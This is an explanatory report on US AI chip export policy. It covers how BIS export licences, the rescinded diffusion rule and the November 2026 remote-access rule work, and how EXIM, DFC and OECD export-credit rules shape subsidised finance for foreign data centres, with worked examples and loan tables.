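# Export Licences and Subsidised Finance in AI Chip Export Policy

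## What are the two instruments, and what is each meant to achieve?

Governments can use export licences and subsidised finance to influence who gets advanced AI chips. A seller needs a licence to ship a controlled product abroad legally. Subsidised finance is public money, provided as a loan, guarantee or insurance, that helps a foreign customer pay. Both tools are decades old, but using them together for AI chips dates from 2025 and is mostly American.

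### The chips, and why governments care where they go

An advanced AI chip is a data-centre processor that trains AI models or runs them for users and is fast enough to fall under US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes the export rules and decides licence applications, rates chips by a score called total processing performance (TPP). The newest American rule has a threshold of 12 million TPP, which is the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, at 16,000 TPP each, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The largest AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips.

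American companies, chiefly Nvidia followed by AMD, design most of these chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes most of them. Huawei is the main Chinese rival. The buyers are cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, AI developers, and lately governments that want computing capacity in their own countries. Foreign sales matter a great deal to American chip firms. The America First Policy Institute, in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, reports that the United States accounted for 19.2% of world demand for semiconductors in 2024 and American companies for 50.4% of the world market. These figures cover all semiconductors, so they are only a rough guide to the trade in AI chips.

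Training a leading AI model takes a great many AI chips, so a state that controls the supply has leverage over its rivals. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes American controls since October 2022 as part of a larger effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier models, whether for military or civilian purposes. But programmers who learn Nvidia's software, CUDA, tend to stay with Nvidia hardware, and a country that has built its data centres around one supplier will find it expensive to switch. The same government may therefore want to keep chips from some buyers and promote their sale to others.

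### A shipment that needs permission

An export licence is the government permission legally required to ship a controlled item to a given place, user or use. Until November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), US rules required one for sales of advanced chips to about 40 countries. They also required one for sales anywhere in the world to a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

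Suppose an American server maker sells 2,000 top-end Nvidia chips to a Malaysian-owned data centre. Before 19 November 2026 it could normally ship them without a licence. Since then it has had to apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first, because BIS added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that need a licence. BIS cited diversion, the passing on of a lawfully exported chip to a buyer or use that the rules forbid. BIS can now refuse the Malaysian sale, allow it, or allow it on conditions. Its January 2026 policy for certain chips bound for China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), gives an idea of the possible conditions. Under the Federal Register text, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what customers in the United States receive. The buyer must also check its own customers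 to prevent unauthorised remote access. Remote access means using chips in someone else's data centre, usually by renting them.

### A loan for a foreign data centre

Subsidised finance means government loans, guarantees or insurance on better terms than the buyer could get from private lenders. Two American agencies matter most here. The Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM) finances foreign purchases of American goods and services. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank of the United States*, it is a wholly government-owned corporation whose purposes include stepping in when private lenders cannot or will not offer acceptable terms. The US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) lends to projects abroad and can invest in them.

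Suppose a telecoms company in a lower-income country wants $100 million of American servers for a new data centre. Its local bank asks 12% interest, and foreign banks will not lend because they cannot judge the risk. EXIM then guarantees the loan, promising to repay the lender if the company does not, and an international bank agrees to lend at 7%. The company saves about $5 million in interest in the first year. The guarantee makes a purchase that looked too expensive possible because the public takes on a risk that private lenders refused. EXIM's scheme for AI exports covers chips, servers, storage, networking and cooling equipment. EXIM launched it as ExportAI and now calls it ExportSI, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI) in federal usage.

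A loan does not exempt the buyer from export licensing. If sensitive chips require a licence, Commerce must approve it before EXIM can close the deal, according to a description of the scheme reported by Alper and Nellis of Reuters in May 2026 in *Trump administration seeks to supercharge US AI exports with billions in financing*.

### What a licence requirement is for

A government requires export licences so that it can refuse a sale or attach conditions to it. On 23 November 2026, the US Commerce Department put seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that need a licence for American goods, with a presumption that BIS will refuse to grant one. One of them is Megaspeed, a cloud partner of Nvidia. US authorities have investigated it since 2024 over suspected diversion of chips to China, according to a Reuters report relayed by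 the Syrian state news agency SANA in *الولايات المتحدة تدرج "ميغاسبيد" وشركة تابعة لـ"علي بابا" على قائمة القيود التجارية* (2026). Megaspeed has said it trades lawfully. Alibaba, whose affiliate is also on the list, called that listing a mistake.

The other decision that Monday favoured the buyer. The U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Of these, 100,000 are for the national AI company QAI and 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate there. The deal includes requirements on physical security, remote access and customer checks, which BIS is to monitor. Qatar has plenty of money but lacked permission to buy the chips, which is presumably why it accepted the terms. The announcement contains no penalty for breaking them,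 though BIS could hold back the next shipment.

### What finance is for

Subsidised finance, unlike a licence requirement, is meant to increase exports. President Trump's Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), made it US policy to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries by spreading American AI abroad. The order created the American AI Exports Program (called the American SI Exports Program since autumn 2026), under which Commerce selects packages of chips, models and applications for priority government support. EXIM introduced its own scheme in May 2026 and spoke of "potentially billions in financing" and of allies building on American technology (EXIM, 2026).

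*Promoting the Stack*, a paper by the think tank IAPS, suggests why some of the richest companies in the world might need a government's help to sell. American firms may neglect poorer countries because there is less money to make there, while Washington cares about some of those countries for foreign policy reasons. Chinese companies, by contrast, sell simple ready-made packages, which Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, gave as a reason for offering whole packages too. On this view, subsidised finance is for sales that matter more to the state than to the seller. It could hardly support much more, since EXIM can have at most $135 billion outstanding across all its business, while America's five largest builders of AI infrastructure had committed at least $660 billion for 2026 alone, according to the America First Policy Institute.

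Supporters also hope that finance will bind buyers to American technology. The institute argues that the country with the most developers and the most compatible software wins. Its favourite precedent is mobile telephony, where the European GSM standard beat an American one because more companies adopted it, although the institute considers the American standard technically better. This argument is plausible for software that programmers choose for themselves. It is less clear that a subsidised data centre has the same effect, since its owner can run Chinese models on American chips. IAPS says Washington prefers to sell whole packages because a buyer who takes the models and applications along with the hardware is less likely to turn to China for them. Some buyers see being bound in this way as a danger. France put its public health data platform on Microsoft's cloud, spent years arguing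 about possible American access to the data, and eventually moved to a French supplier, according to Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026).

### One rival, two strategies

Officials defend both export licences and subsidised finance as ways to compete with China, sometimes in the same statement. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said in a single sentence that it was "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology" and to keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security.

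Export licences and subsidised finance don't conflict when they apply to very different buyers, such as a Chinese military laboratory and a Japanese hospital. They can conflict in third countries. Someone worried about diversion sees a big new data centre in Malaysia as a place where Chinese companies might rent chips they cannot import, while an export promoter sees a customer who could otherwise buy from Huawei. If Washington requires a licence, the American offer becomes slower and less certain, which gives competitors an advantage. If it offers cheap loans instead, more chips go to places that BIS will find hard to monitor.

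This argument was already under way in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said it would build "a trusted technological ecosystem", while Nvidia complained that it risked "squandering America's hard-won technological advantage", as Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. But on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department made public a new rule that widened the licence requirement, and on the same day it selected 33 consortia (groups of companies) to sell American AI abroad. The selected consortia get benefits including priority in export reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. The department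 is therefore offering them a quicker way through a requirement it had just extended.

If a buyer who is refused a licence goes without the chips, the policy has worked. If it buys Chinese equipment instead, the refusal has lost America a customer and perhaps gained little, unless the Chinese chips are much worse. Just Security's contributors think that a chip shortage still keeps China from matching the most advanced American packages, but that state backing will make up for some of the gap.

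### Which buyers each instrument can move

It helps to sort buyers by whether Washington trusts them and whether they can pay on the terms that private lenders offer.

| | Able to pay | Unable to pay on private terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted** | Buys anyway. A licence requirement mostly adds delay, and a loan mostly replaces private money. | Finance can bring about a purchase. A licence requirement can only hinder it. |
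| **Risky** | A licence can block the sale or set conditions. A cheap loan offers the buyer little. | A refusal changes little while the buyer has no money. Finance could create the sale, along with the risk. |

Subsidised finance is most likely to be wasted on trusted buyers who can pay without it. The first project the administration marketed under the Exports Program was a data centre in South Korea, a close ally with a sophisticated technology sector. Just Security's essay cites this as a sign that the programme may subsidise sales that would have happened anyway. Such sales lower the programme's additionality, the share of financed sales that would not have happened without public finance.

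Trusted buyers who cannot pay seem to be the natural customers for a loan, but a project that no private lender will fund may simply be a bad one. Just Security's contributors accept that the deals that most need support are also the most likely to become white elephants.

For risky buyers who can pay, the licence is almost the only instrument that matters, as Megaspeed and Qatar show in opposite ways. Risky buyers without money are harder cases. Refusing to finance them avoids the risk of American chips being diverted, but a Chinese state lender may finance them instead, and an American licence cannot stop a Chinese loan. IAPS sees some room for a middle course, in which the government could support buyers who accept limits on how they use American hardware. Running only American models, for applications agreed in advance, would sharply reduce the risk of diversion. But buyers may not want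 a data centre on those terms, and IAPS notes that few customers build one for a fixed list of uses.

The US also changes which countries it treats as trusted or risky. Before the November rule, the America First Policy Institute complained that chips for the United Arab Emirates went through strict reviews while most shipments to Malaysia, which it regarded as a hub for diversion, needed no licence. Shipments to Malaysia now need one. So do shipments to the Emirates under the new rule, except in deals among preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A buyer in Malaysia with an American parent can still avoid the requirement, so BIS is judging companies as well as countries. The grid also leaves out whether a country wants to buy American chips. France could pay and Washington trusted it, but it did not want to depend on an American supplier, and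 neither a licence nor a loan can change that.

### Timeline

- 7 October 2022: BIS issues licence controls on advanced computing chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) later expands.
- January 2025: The Biden administration publishes the diffusion rule, which nobody ever enforces.
- 23 July 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14320, the basis of the American AI Exports Program.
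- 21 May 2026: EXIM's board approves the ExportAI Initiative, as Caldwell (2026), in *Agency Approves ExportAI Initiative in Trump Tech Dominance Push*, reports.
- 16 November 2026: BIS makes public its rule on remote access, in force from 19 November, and Commerce selects the first 33 export consortia.
- December 2026: Congress must renew EXIM's mandate or let the bank close, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline*.

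## How does an export licence for an AI chip work?

An American server maker that wants to sell 2,000 Nvidia chips to a Malaysian-owned data centre has to work out for itself whether BIS's published rules require a licence. The answer depends on what the chip is, where it is going, who owns the buyer and what the buyer will do with it. If the server maker gets the answer wrong, it has broken the law.

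### Working out whether a sale needs a licence

The exporter first checks whether the chip is on BIS's list of controlled products, where advanced AI chips have the code 3A090 and the servers that contain them 4A090. A chip's TPP largely determines whether it is listed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), TPP is twice the chip's top rate of multiply-accumulate operations (a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in running a neural network), times the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can do about 494.75 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832. BIS takes the rate from the manufacturer's performance claims. Since 2023 it has also looked at performance density, roughly TPP divided by the area of the chip. Chips just under the density limit may fall into a "gray zone"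 where the seller must notify BIS before shipping, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

The licence requirement also depends on the chip's destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and an exporter needs a licence to ship these chips to any country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that is not also in A:5 or A:6, the groups for closer partners, as Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) explains. D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The other two groups include countries not usually considered US enemies, such as Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Vietnam, according to a 2023 list in ArentFox Schiff's *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May*. Malaysia was in none of these groups, but BIS added it to the licence requirement by name in November 2026.

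The exporter also has to trace the buyer's ownership up to the ultimate parent. A data centre in Paris can normally buy H100s without a licence if a French company owns it, but not if the ultimate parent is in Shanghai.

Finally, the exporter needs a licence for almost any sale if it knows that the chips are for a forbidden use, such as weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Under the export rules, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability of such a use, so avoiding questions does not protect the seller. The Malaysian sale already needs a licence because of its destination.

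### From application to decision

The server maker applies to BIS, naming the goods, the parties and the intended use. Under Executive Order 12981, which has governed the process since 1995, BIS has nine days to act on the application or refer it to other departments, chiefly State, Defense and Energy. They have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If they disagree, the case goes up through a series of committees and can in principle reach the President. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, but some steps, such as an inspection of the buyer before approval, don't count towards that limit, so a case can take longer.

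BIS decides each application under the review policy for that kind of sale. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant gives it a strong reason to approve. This still applies to most direct sales to China and other embargoed countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason to refuse. Case-by-case review has no default. In January 2026, BIS moved some chips for China, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

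The Malaysian application gets a case-by-case review. BIS will consider the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well Malaysia's own export controls work, and how far its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review (2026). A well-run data centre could therefore be refused chips because of its government's record. According to Legal 500, "case-by-case" means that BIS will be open to issuing licences. That may be right, but the policy would allow BIS to approve nine Malaysian applications in ten or one in ten, and applicants have to guess which it will be.

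Breaking a licence condition is an offence, like shipping without a licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the system, allows criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation and up to 20 years in prison. The civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If the 2,000 chips cost $30,000 each, the civil penalty could reach $120 million. BIS can also bar a company from dealing in American exports, which probably matters most to a foreign reseller with no assets in the United States.

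### The diffusion rule

By 2024 this system had an obvious gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an interview recorded when the rule came out, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly Meta's worldwide total at the start of 2024. Some of this was for American companies, but he thought a lot of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese firms.

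In January 2025, the Biden administration required a licence for advanced chips everywhere, but relaxed the requirement by country. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the result to wartime rationing. A group of close allies, 18 of them according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), had almost free access, and embargoed countries had none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, had a national cap on the total TPP that their data centres could import. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each customer, needed no licence. The White House described this limit as roughly 1,700 advanced chips.

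A company could get round a national cap by becoming an authorised data centre. BIS had created this status in October 2024 so that approved operators could receive chips quickly, without a separate licence for each order (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, 2024). The diffusion rule split it into a universal version, which limited where in the world an operator could put its computing power, and a national version. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed, a company in a middle-tier country that obtained the national status could import more than six times the TPP otherwise available to its entire country. Companies without it had to compete for what was left of the country's quota. The rule also put the weights of the most advanced AI models, the numbers that make up a trained model, under export control for the first time.

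The main complaint about the diffusion rule was that it punished friendly countries. Poland is a NATO member, yet a Polish cloud company would have had to satisfy Washington about its customers and its dealings with embargoed countries to compete on roughly equal terms with an American one. Others thought the rule's caps would send customers to other suppliers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after which foreign manufacturers advertised satellites without American parts. He blames Biden-era controls for giving foreign AI competitors a similar opening, and cites Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. The worry is fair for licensing in general, but his account is poor evidence against the diffusion rule, which nobody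 enforced and which changed little for China, where older controls already applied.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". But it did not repeal the rule, which stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months, leaving companies "to engage in risk-based decisions for compliance", according to the law firm Pillsbury. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to look into this. Commerce argued that its press release only began a process. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) rejected that argument and concluded that a blanket decision not to enforce a rule is itself a rule, which Commerce has to send to Congress before it can take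 effect.

BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule in November 2026. This removed the tiers, the caps, the control on model weights and the authorised status for data centres. A Malaysian operator no longer faces a national quota, but it has also lost its route to a standing approval.

### The November 2026 rule

The replacement, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", is an interim final rule, meaning that it applies while BIS is still collecting comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. The most important part requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the seller knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing power to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. Aggregate TPP is simply the scores of all the chips added together. At the H100's exact score the 758th chip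 crosses the line, against 750 at the rounded score of 16,000. Newer chips get there much sooner, as National Law Review calculates:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Four of Nvidia's current racks, each holding 72 B300s, are enough to exceed the threshold. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low" and predicts that more companies will exceed it than would have exceeded the small-order allowance in the diffusion rule. But the allowance counted chips shipped to a customer in a year, whereas the threshold counts only the computing power that restricted companies use, so a data centre with 50,000 chips and no such customers is well within it.

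BIS counts "linked data centres" together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer over several buildings. Sites are linked if they share resources and workloads as one system, and a digital connection is enough. It is less clear how BIS treats many small customers. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in one data centre. WilmerHale describes the threshold as covering the access that restricted "companies" receive, which would put the data centre over it. Katten refers to computing power for "a" restricted company and advises operators to keep count for each customer group, which would leave the data centre well under. BIS may have to settle this after the comment period.

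The seller does most of the work and now has to find out about its customer's customers. The server maker must get information from the data centre about how it checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller can clear up the doubt before shipping. The rule also covers some customers with no Chinese owners, such as a Singaporean company that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, and their use counts towards the threshold too.

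The obligation continues after delivery. If a data centre later starts serving restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats this as a new transfer of its chips, even though they have not moved, and the operator needs a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a seller that ships without a licence must warn the buyer about this. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but has no answer by then, according to lawyers in Legal 500.

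An exception covers computing power that a customer uses only for a commercial recommender system, which suggests products or videos. The exception could help social media and shopping companies, provided the software generates no new content and someone files a report with BIS. Katten noticed that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exception, because it describes operators serving recommender systems as needing a licence after the 90 days.

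The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because a chip installed there has not been exported. It therefore does not stop a Chinese company from renting computing power from a data centre in Texas. This seems at odds with the rule's purpose, though American authorities can at least inspect the data centre.

Since October 2023 exporters have needed a licence to ship chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now maintains that this rule always covered a data centre in which such a company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the computing power, and invites companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

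A Chinese company renting chips meets the one-half test first in data centres with fewer than about 1,516 H100s, and the 12 million TPP test first in larger ones. If it rents 501 of the 1,000 H100s in a small data centre, it has over half the chips but is well short of 12 million TPP. If it rents 758 of the 2,000 in the Malaysian data centre, it is over the TPP threshold with only 38% of the chips.

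### The five added countries and the Emirates

The separate licence requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. National Law Review notes that, after BIS tightened the controls on China, South-East Asian countries became some of the world's largest importers of American AI chips, out of proportion to their economies. Commerce can add more countries, and has threatened import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion, as The Vanguard USA reported.

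If Microsoft were building the Malaysian data centre, the exemption for buyers with an American parent would let the server maker ship the same 2,000 chips without a licence. The server maker would have to send BIS a monthly report listing the product, quantity, TPP, destination and the parties' ultimate parents. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in those five countries. The exemption does not cover the remote access control, and WilmerHale finds no exception to that control for data centres that American companies run. Microsoft would therefore still need a licence to rent 800 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese company.

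Lawyers disagree about how the November rule treats the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight lists the licence requirement for the Emirates as new. The alert in Legal 500 describes the rule as preserving the country's favourable treatment, with a presumption of approval, and National Law Review's summary does not mention the Emirates. Legal 500's account seems more accurate, because exporters already needed a licence for the Emirates in 2023. In July 2026 BIS moved the country from group D:4 to group A:5, which would have ended the requirement, so BIS wrote a special one for the Emirates into the same section of the regulations, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes. The November rule amended that section again, which may be why the requirement looks new.

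Either way, the list of organisations that can receive chips there without a licence includes Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. It also includes the Emirati AI company G42 and its cloud business Core42, but their approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation. The two can stay on the list by becoming "U.S. companies" or applying to BIS for approval. Being on the list does not exempt an organisation from the remote access control.

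### Can BIS regulate renting?

In advisory opinions going back to 2009, BIS told companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes a bill meant to change this by amending the 2018 Act. The House of Representatives passed its version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that this version would let BIS issue licences and impose penalties for remote access to controlled items if using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The Senate version covers cloud infrastructure and is meant to exclude low-risk software services.

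BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the bureau thought it lacked the power to control remote access. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, acknowledges that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) says the bill creates no new controls and only extends existing authority to remote access, which implies that this authority did not already cover it. But Congress often passes laws to settle a doubt, so a bill that makes the power explicit doesn't prove that BIS lacked it.

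BIS can also argue that it is regulating hardware rather than a service, since the November rule applies to the chips themselves and export controls have long depended on what the buyer will do with a product. On this view, blocking a shipment of chips to a data centre that will serve the Chinese army is no different from blocking a shipment to the army. TechCrunch reported that BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" in the rule.

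Licensing works well for chips that have yet to leave the seller, but much less well for chips that have been in Kuala Lumpur for two years. If their owner signs a new Chinese customer, no goods move and no American takes part, so BIS can regulate the change of customer only by calling it a "transfer (in-country)". The 90-day deadline has the same weakness. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licences for existing services would lift.

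The claim that the 2023 control always covered renting is also hard to reconcile with BIS's May 2025 policy statement on cloud providers that train AI models for Chinese companies. According to Mondaq's account of that month's guidance, BIS described such training as a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. If BIS had thought a licence was already necessary whenever a Chinese company was the main user, it would presumably have said so. BIS could reply that its reading covers only majority users and that the statement was about something else, but companies that relied on the older advice have a reasonable complaint.

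A court may not settle any of this soon. The 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies, so an operator would have to argue that BIS had gone beyond the statute altogether, and a company that depends on BIS for its next licence has good reason not to sue. Congress could end the argument by passing the Remote Access Security Act, but it shows little sign of doing so this year. The bill was waiting in the Senate Banking Committee in the spring, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence act, and she did not name it among them. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

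### What a licence cannot do

Even with undisputed authority, BIS can only permit or forbid a sale; it can't make anyone buy. For example, BIS has been willing to consider sales of the H200 to China since January 2026, and it is the most advanced chip Nvidia may sell there. But Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling the licensed version and told investors to expect no revenue from China. Eastland's report does not explain why.

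BIS also has little power over chips made without American technology, though it has tried to extend its reach. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world "risks violating" US export rules, and advised companies to ask the supplier for proof that it had the necessary American permissions. A Malaysian company that does no business with the US might take that risk.

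BIS also cannot control the price. If it approves the sale of 2,000 chips, the data centre's owner still has to raise the money, and the licence requirement may make that harder. Katten advises lenders to check a data centre's customers before financing it and to make export control violations count as a default by the borrower.

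## How does government finance make a chip purchase cheaper?

A buyer with an export licence still has to pay for the chips. Suppose a Malaysian data-centre company wants a $500 million cluster (chips, servers and networking that work as one system) and a private bank would charge it 8% a year. A government can reduce that cost by lending the money itself or by taking on the risk that makes the bank charge 8%. It can also buy a stake in the project.

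### Who loses money if the buyer defaults

With a direct loan, EXIM lends to the foreign buyer at a fixed rate, and the buyer uses the money to pay the American seller. With a loan guarantee, a bank makes the loan, and EXIM promises, for a fee, to pay the outstanding principal and interest if the buyer defaults. The bank can therefore lend at close to the rate it would offer a safe borrower. In both cases, EXIM loses whatever it cannot recover after a default, and American taxpayers back EXIM.

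Export credit insurance protects the American exporter, or its bank, rather than the buyer. A server maker might give its customer a year to pay after shipment, which is a form of credit. EXIM covers the exporter if the customer goes bankrupt or a war prevents payment, but only if the exporter has met the policy's conditions, so the exporter keeps some risk. Insurance made up 9.5% of EXIM's exposure (the total it could lose) in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with 46.3% for guarantees and 39.8% for loans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank* (2026).

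The DFC, which backs projects abroad rather than sales of American goods, bears the loss on any loan it makes to the data centre's owner. If it buys shares in the owner instead, it could lose its whole stake while the banks recover most of their money, because a failed company pays its lenders before its shareholders. But the owner owes no fixed payments on shares, which makes it less likely to default on its loans.

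### What the OECD rules allow

Governments that finance exports are tempted to compete by offering cheap credit. According to EXIM's *General Information*, many export credit agencies (public bodies that finance their own country's exports) were lending at well below market rates in the early 1980s, although they had to borrow at market rates themselves. Eleven participants, counting the European Union as one, now limit this competition through the OECD's *Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026). The agreement dates from 1978, and the participants describe it as a "Gentlemen's Agreement", so no court enforces it. They include the United States, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but not China.

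The Arrangement covers public support for exports with a repayment term of two years or more. The buyer has to pay at least 15% of the contract price up front, and public support can cover at most 85% of it. An agency can also support local costs, such as construction work in the buyer's country, up to half the value of the export contract, or 40% in rich OECD countries. For a $500 million cluster in Malaysia, that could mean up to $250 million towards the building and its power supply. The buyer normally repays the principal in equal instalments, at least once a year. The repayment term may not exceed the useful life of the goods or, "as appropriate", of the project that uses them, and it may not exceed 15 years.

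For a fixed-rate public loan, the lowest permitted interest rate is the Commercial Interest Reference Rate (CIRR), which the OECD updates every month for each currency. The CIRR should be close to the rate a first-class company would pay in its home market. OECD's *Financing terms and conditions* notes that floating-rate loans have no minimum interest rate. The lending agency must also add a premium for the risk of default, with a minimum that depends on the country, the buyer and the length of the loan. When an agency guarantees a bank's loan instead, the bank usually sets the interest rate, but the minimum premium still applies.

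The rules are stricter for borrowers in rich OECD and euro-area countries, where agencies may not charge a premium that undercuts private lenders. These countries include South Korea, the site of the first project the administration marketed under the Exports Program. EXIM could offer a Korean buyer a longer loan or more certainty of getting one, but it should not be able to offer much of a discount.

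A participant may match another government's terms even if those terms break the rules, and even if that government never joined the Arrangement. If a Chinese state bank offered the Malaysian company a 20-year loan with no down payment, EXIM could offer the same. But EXIM would first have to find out what the Chinese bank had offered, and the Congressional Research Service notes concern about how opaque China's export finance is. The United States and China tried to negotiate new rules outside the OECD, but the talks stopped in 2020, partly because they disagreed about transparency.

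Following the Arrangement also keeps a government's export credits from counting as prohibited export subsidies under World Trade Organization rules. The United States could leave the Arrangement on 180 days' notice, but it would lose this protection.

### What the loan is worth to the buyer

Under these rules the Malaysian company pays $75 million down and borrows $425 million. In this example, EXIM charges 4.5% interest, and the company repays $85 million of principal at the end of each of the next five years, plus interest on the remaining balance. The 4.5% and the private bank's 8% are illustrative.

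| Year | Owed at start ($m) | Interest at 4.5% ($m) | Total payment ($m) | Value today, discounted at 8% ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 425 | 19.1 | 104.1 | 96.4 |
| 2 | 340 | 15.3 | 100.3 | 86.0 |
| 3 | 255 | 11.5 | 96.5 | 76.6 |
| 4 | 170 | 7.7 | 92.7 | 68.1 |
| 5 | 85 | 3.8 | 88.8 | 60.5 |
| Total | | 57.4 | 482.4 | 387.5 |

The last column divides each payment by 1.08 for every year the lender waits. A bank that wanted to earn 8% would pay only $387.5 million today for these five payments, but EXIM lends $425 million. The difference of about $37 million is the subsidy, equivalent to a 7.5% discount on the cluster for the buyer. The company's interest bill falls by more than that, from $102 million to $57.4 million, but some of that saving arrives years later and is worth less today.

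EXIM could not currently offer a fixed 4.5% unless it was matching a rival. *Interest and premium rates*, published by Norway's export credit agency, Eksfin, gives a minimum rate of 5.26% for dollar loans with an average life of three years, between 15 August and 14 September 2026. The example loan has that average life because its five equal repayments fall, on average, at the end of the third year. At 5.26%, the subsidy falls to about $29 million, or 5.9% of the price, before EXIM adds its required risk premium.

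The next table varies the premium and the loan length. It keeps the minimum rate at 5.26%, although the actual minimum is slightly higher for longer loans.

| Loan term | 4.5% (original example) | 5.26% (minimum rate, no premium) | 6.26% (1-point premium) | 7.26% (2-point premium) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $26m | $21m | $13m | $6m |
| 5 years | $37m | $29m | $19m | $8m |
| 7 years | $48m | $37m | $24m | $10m |
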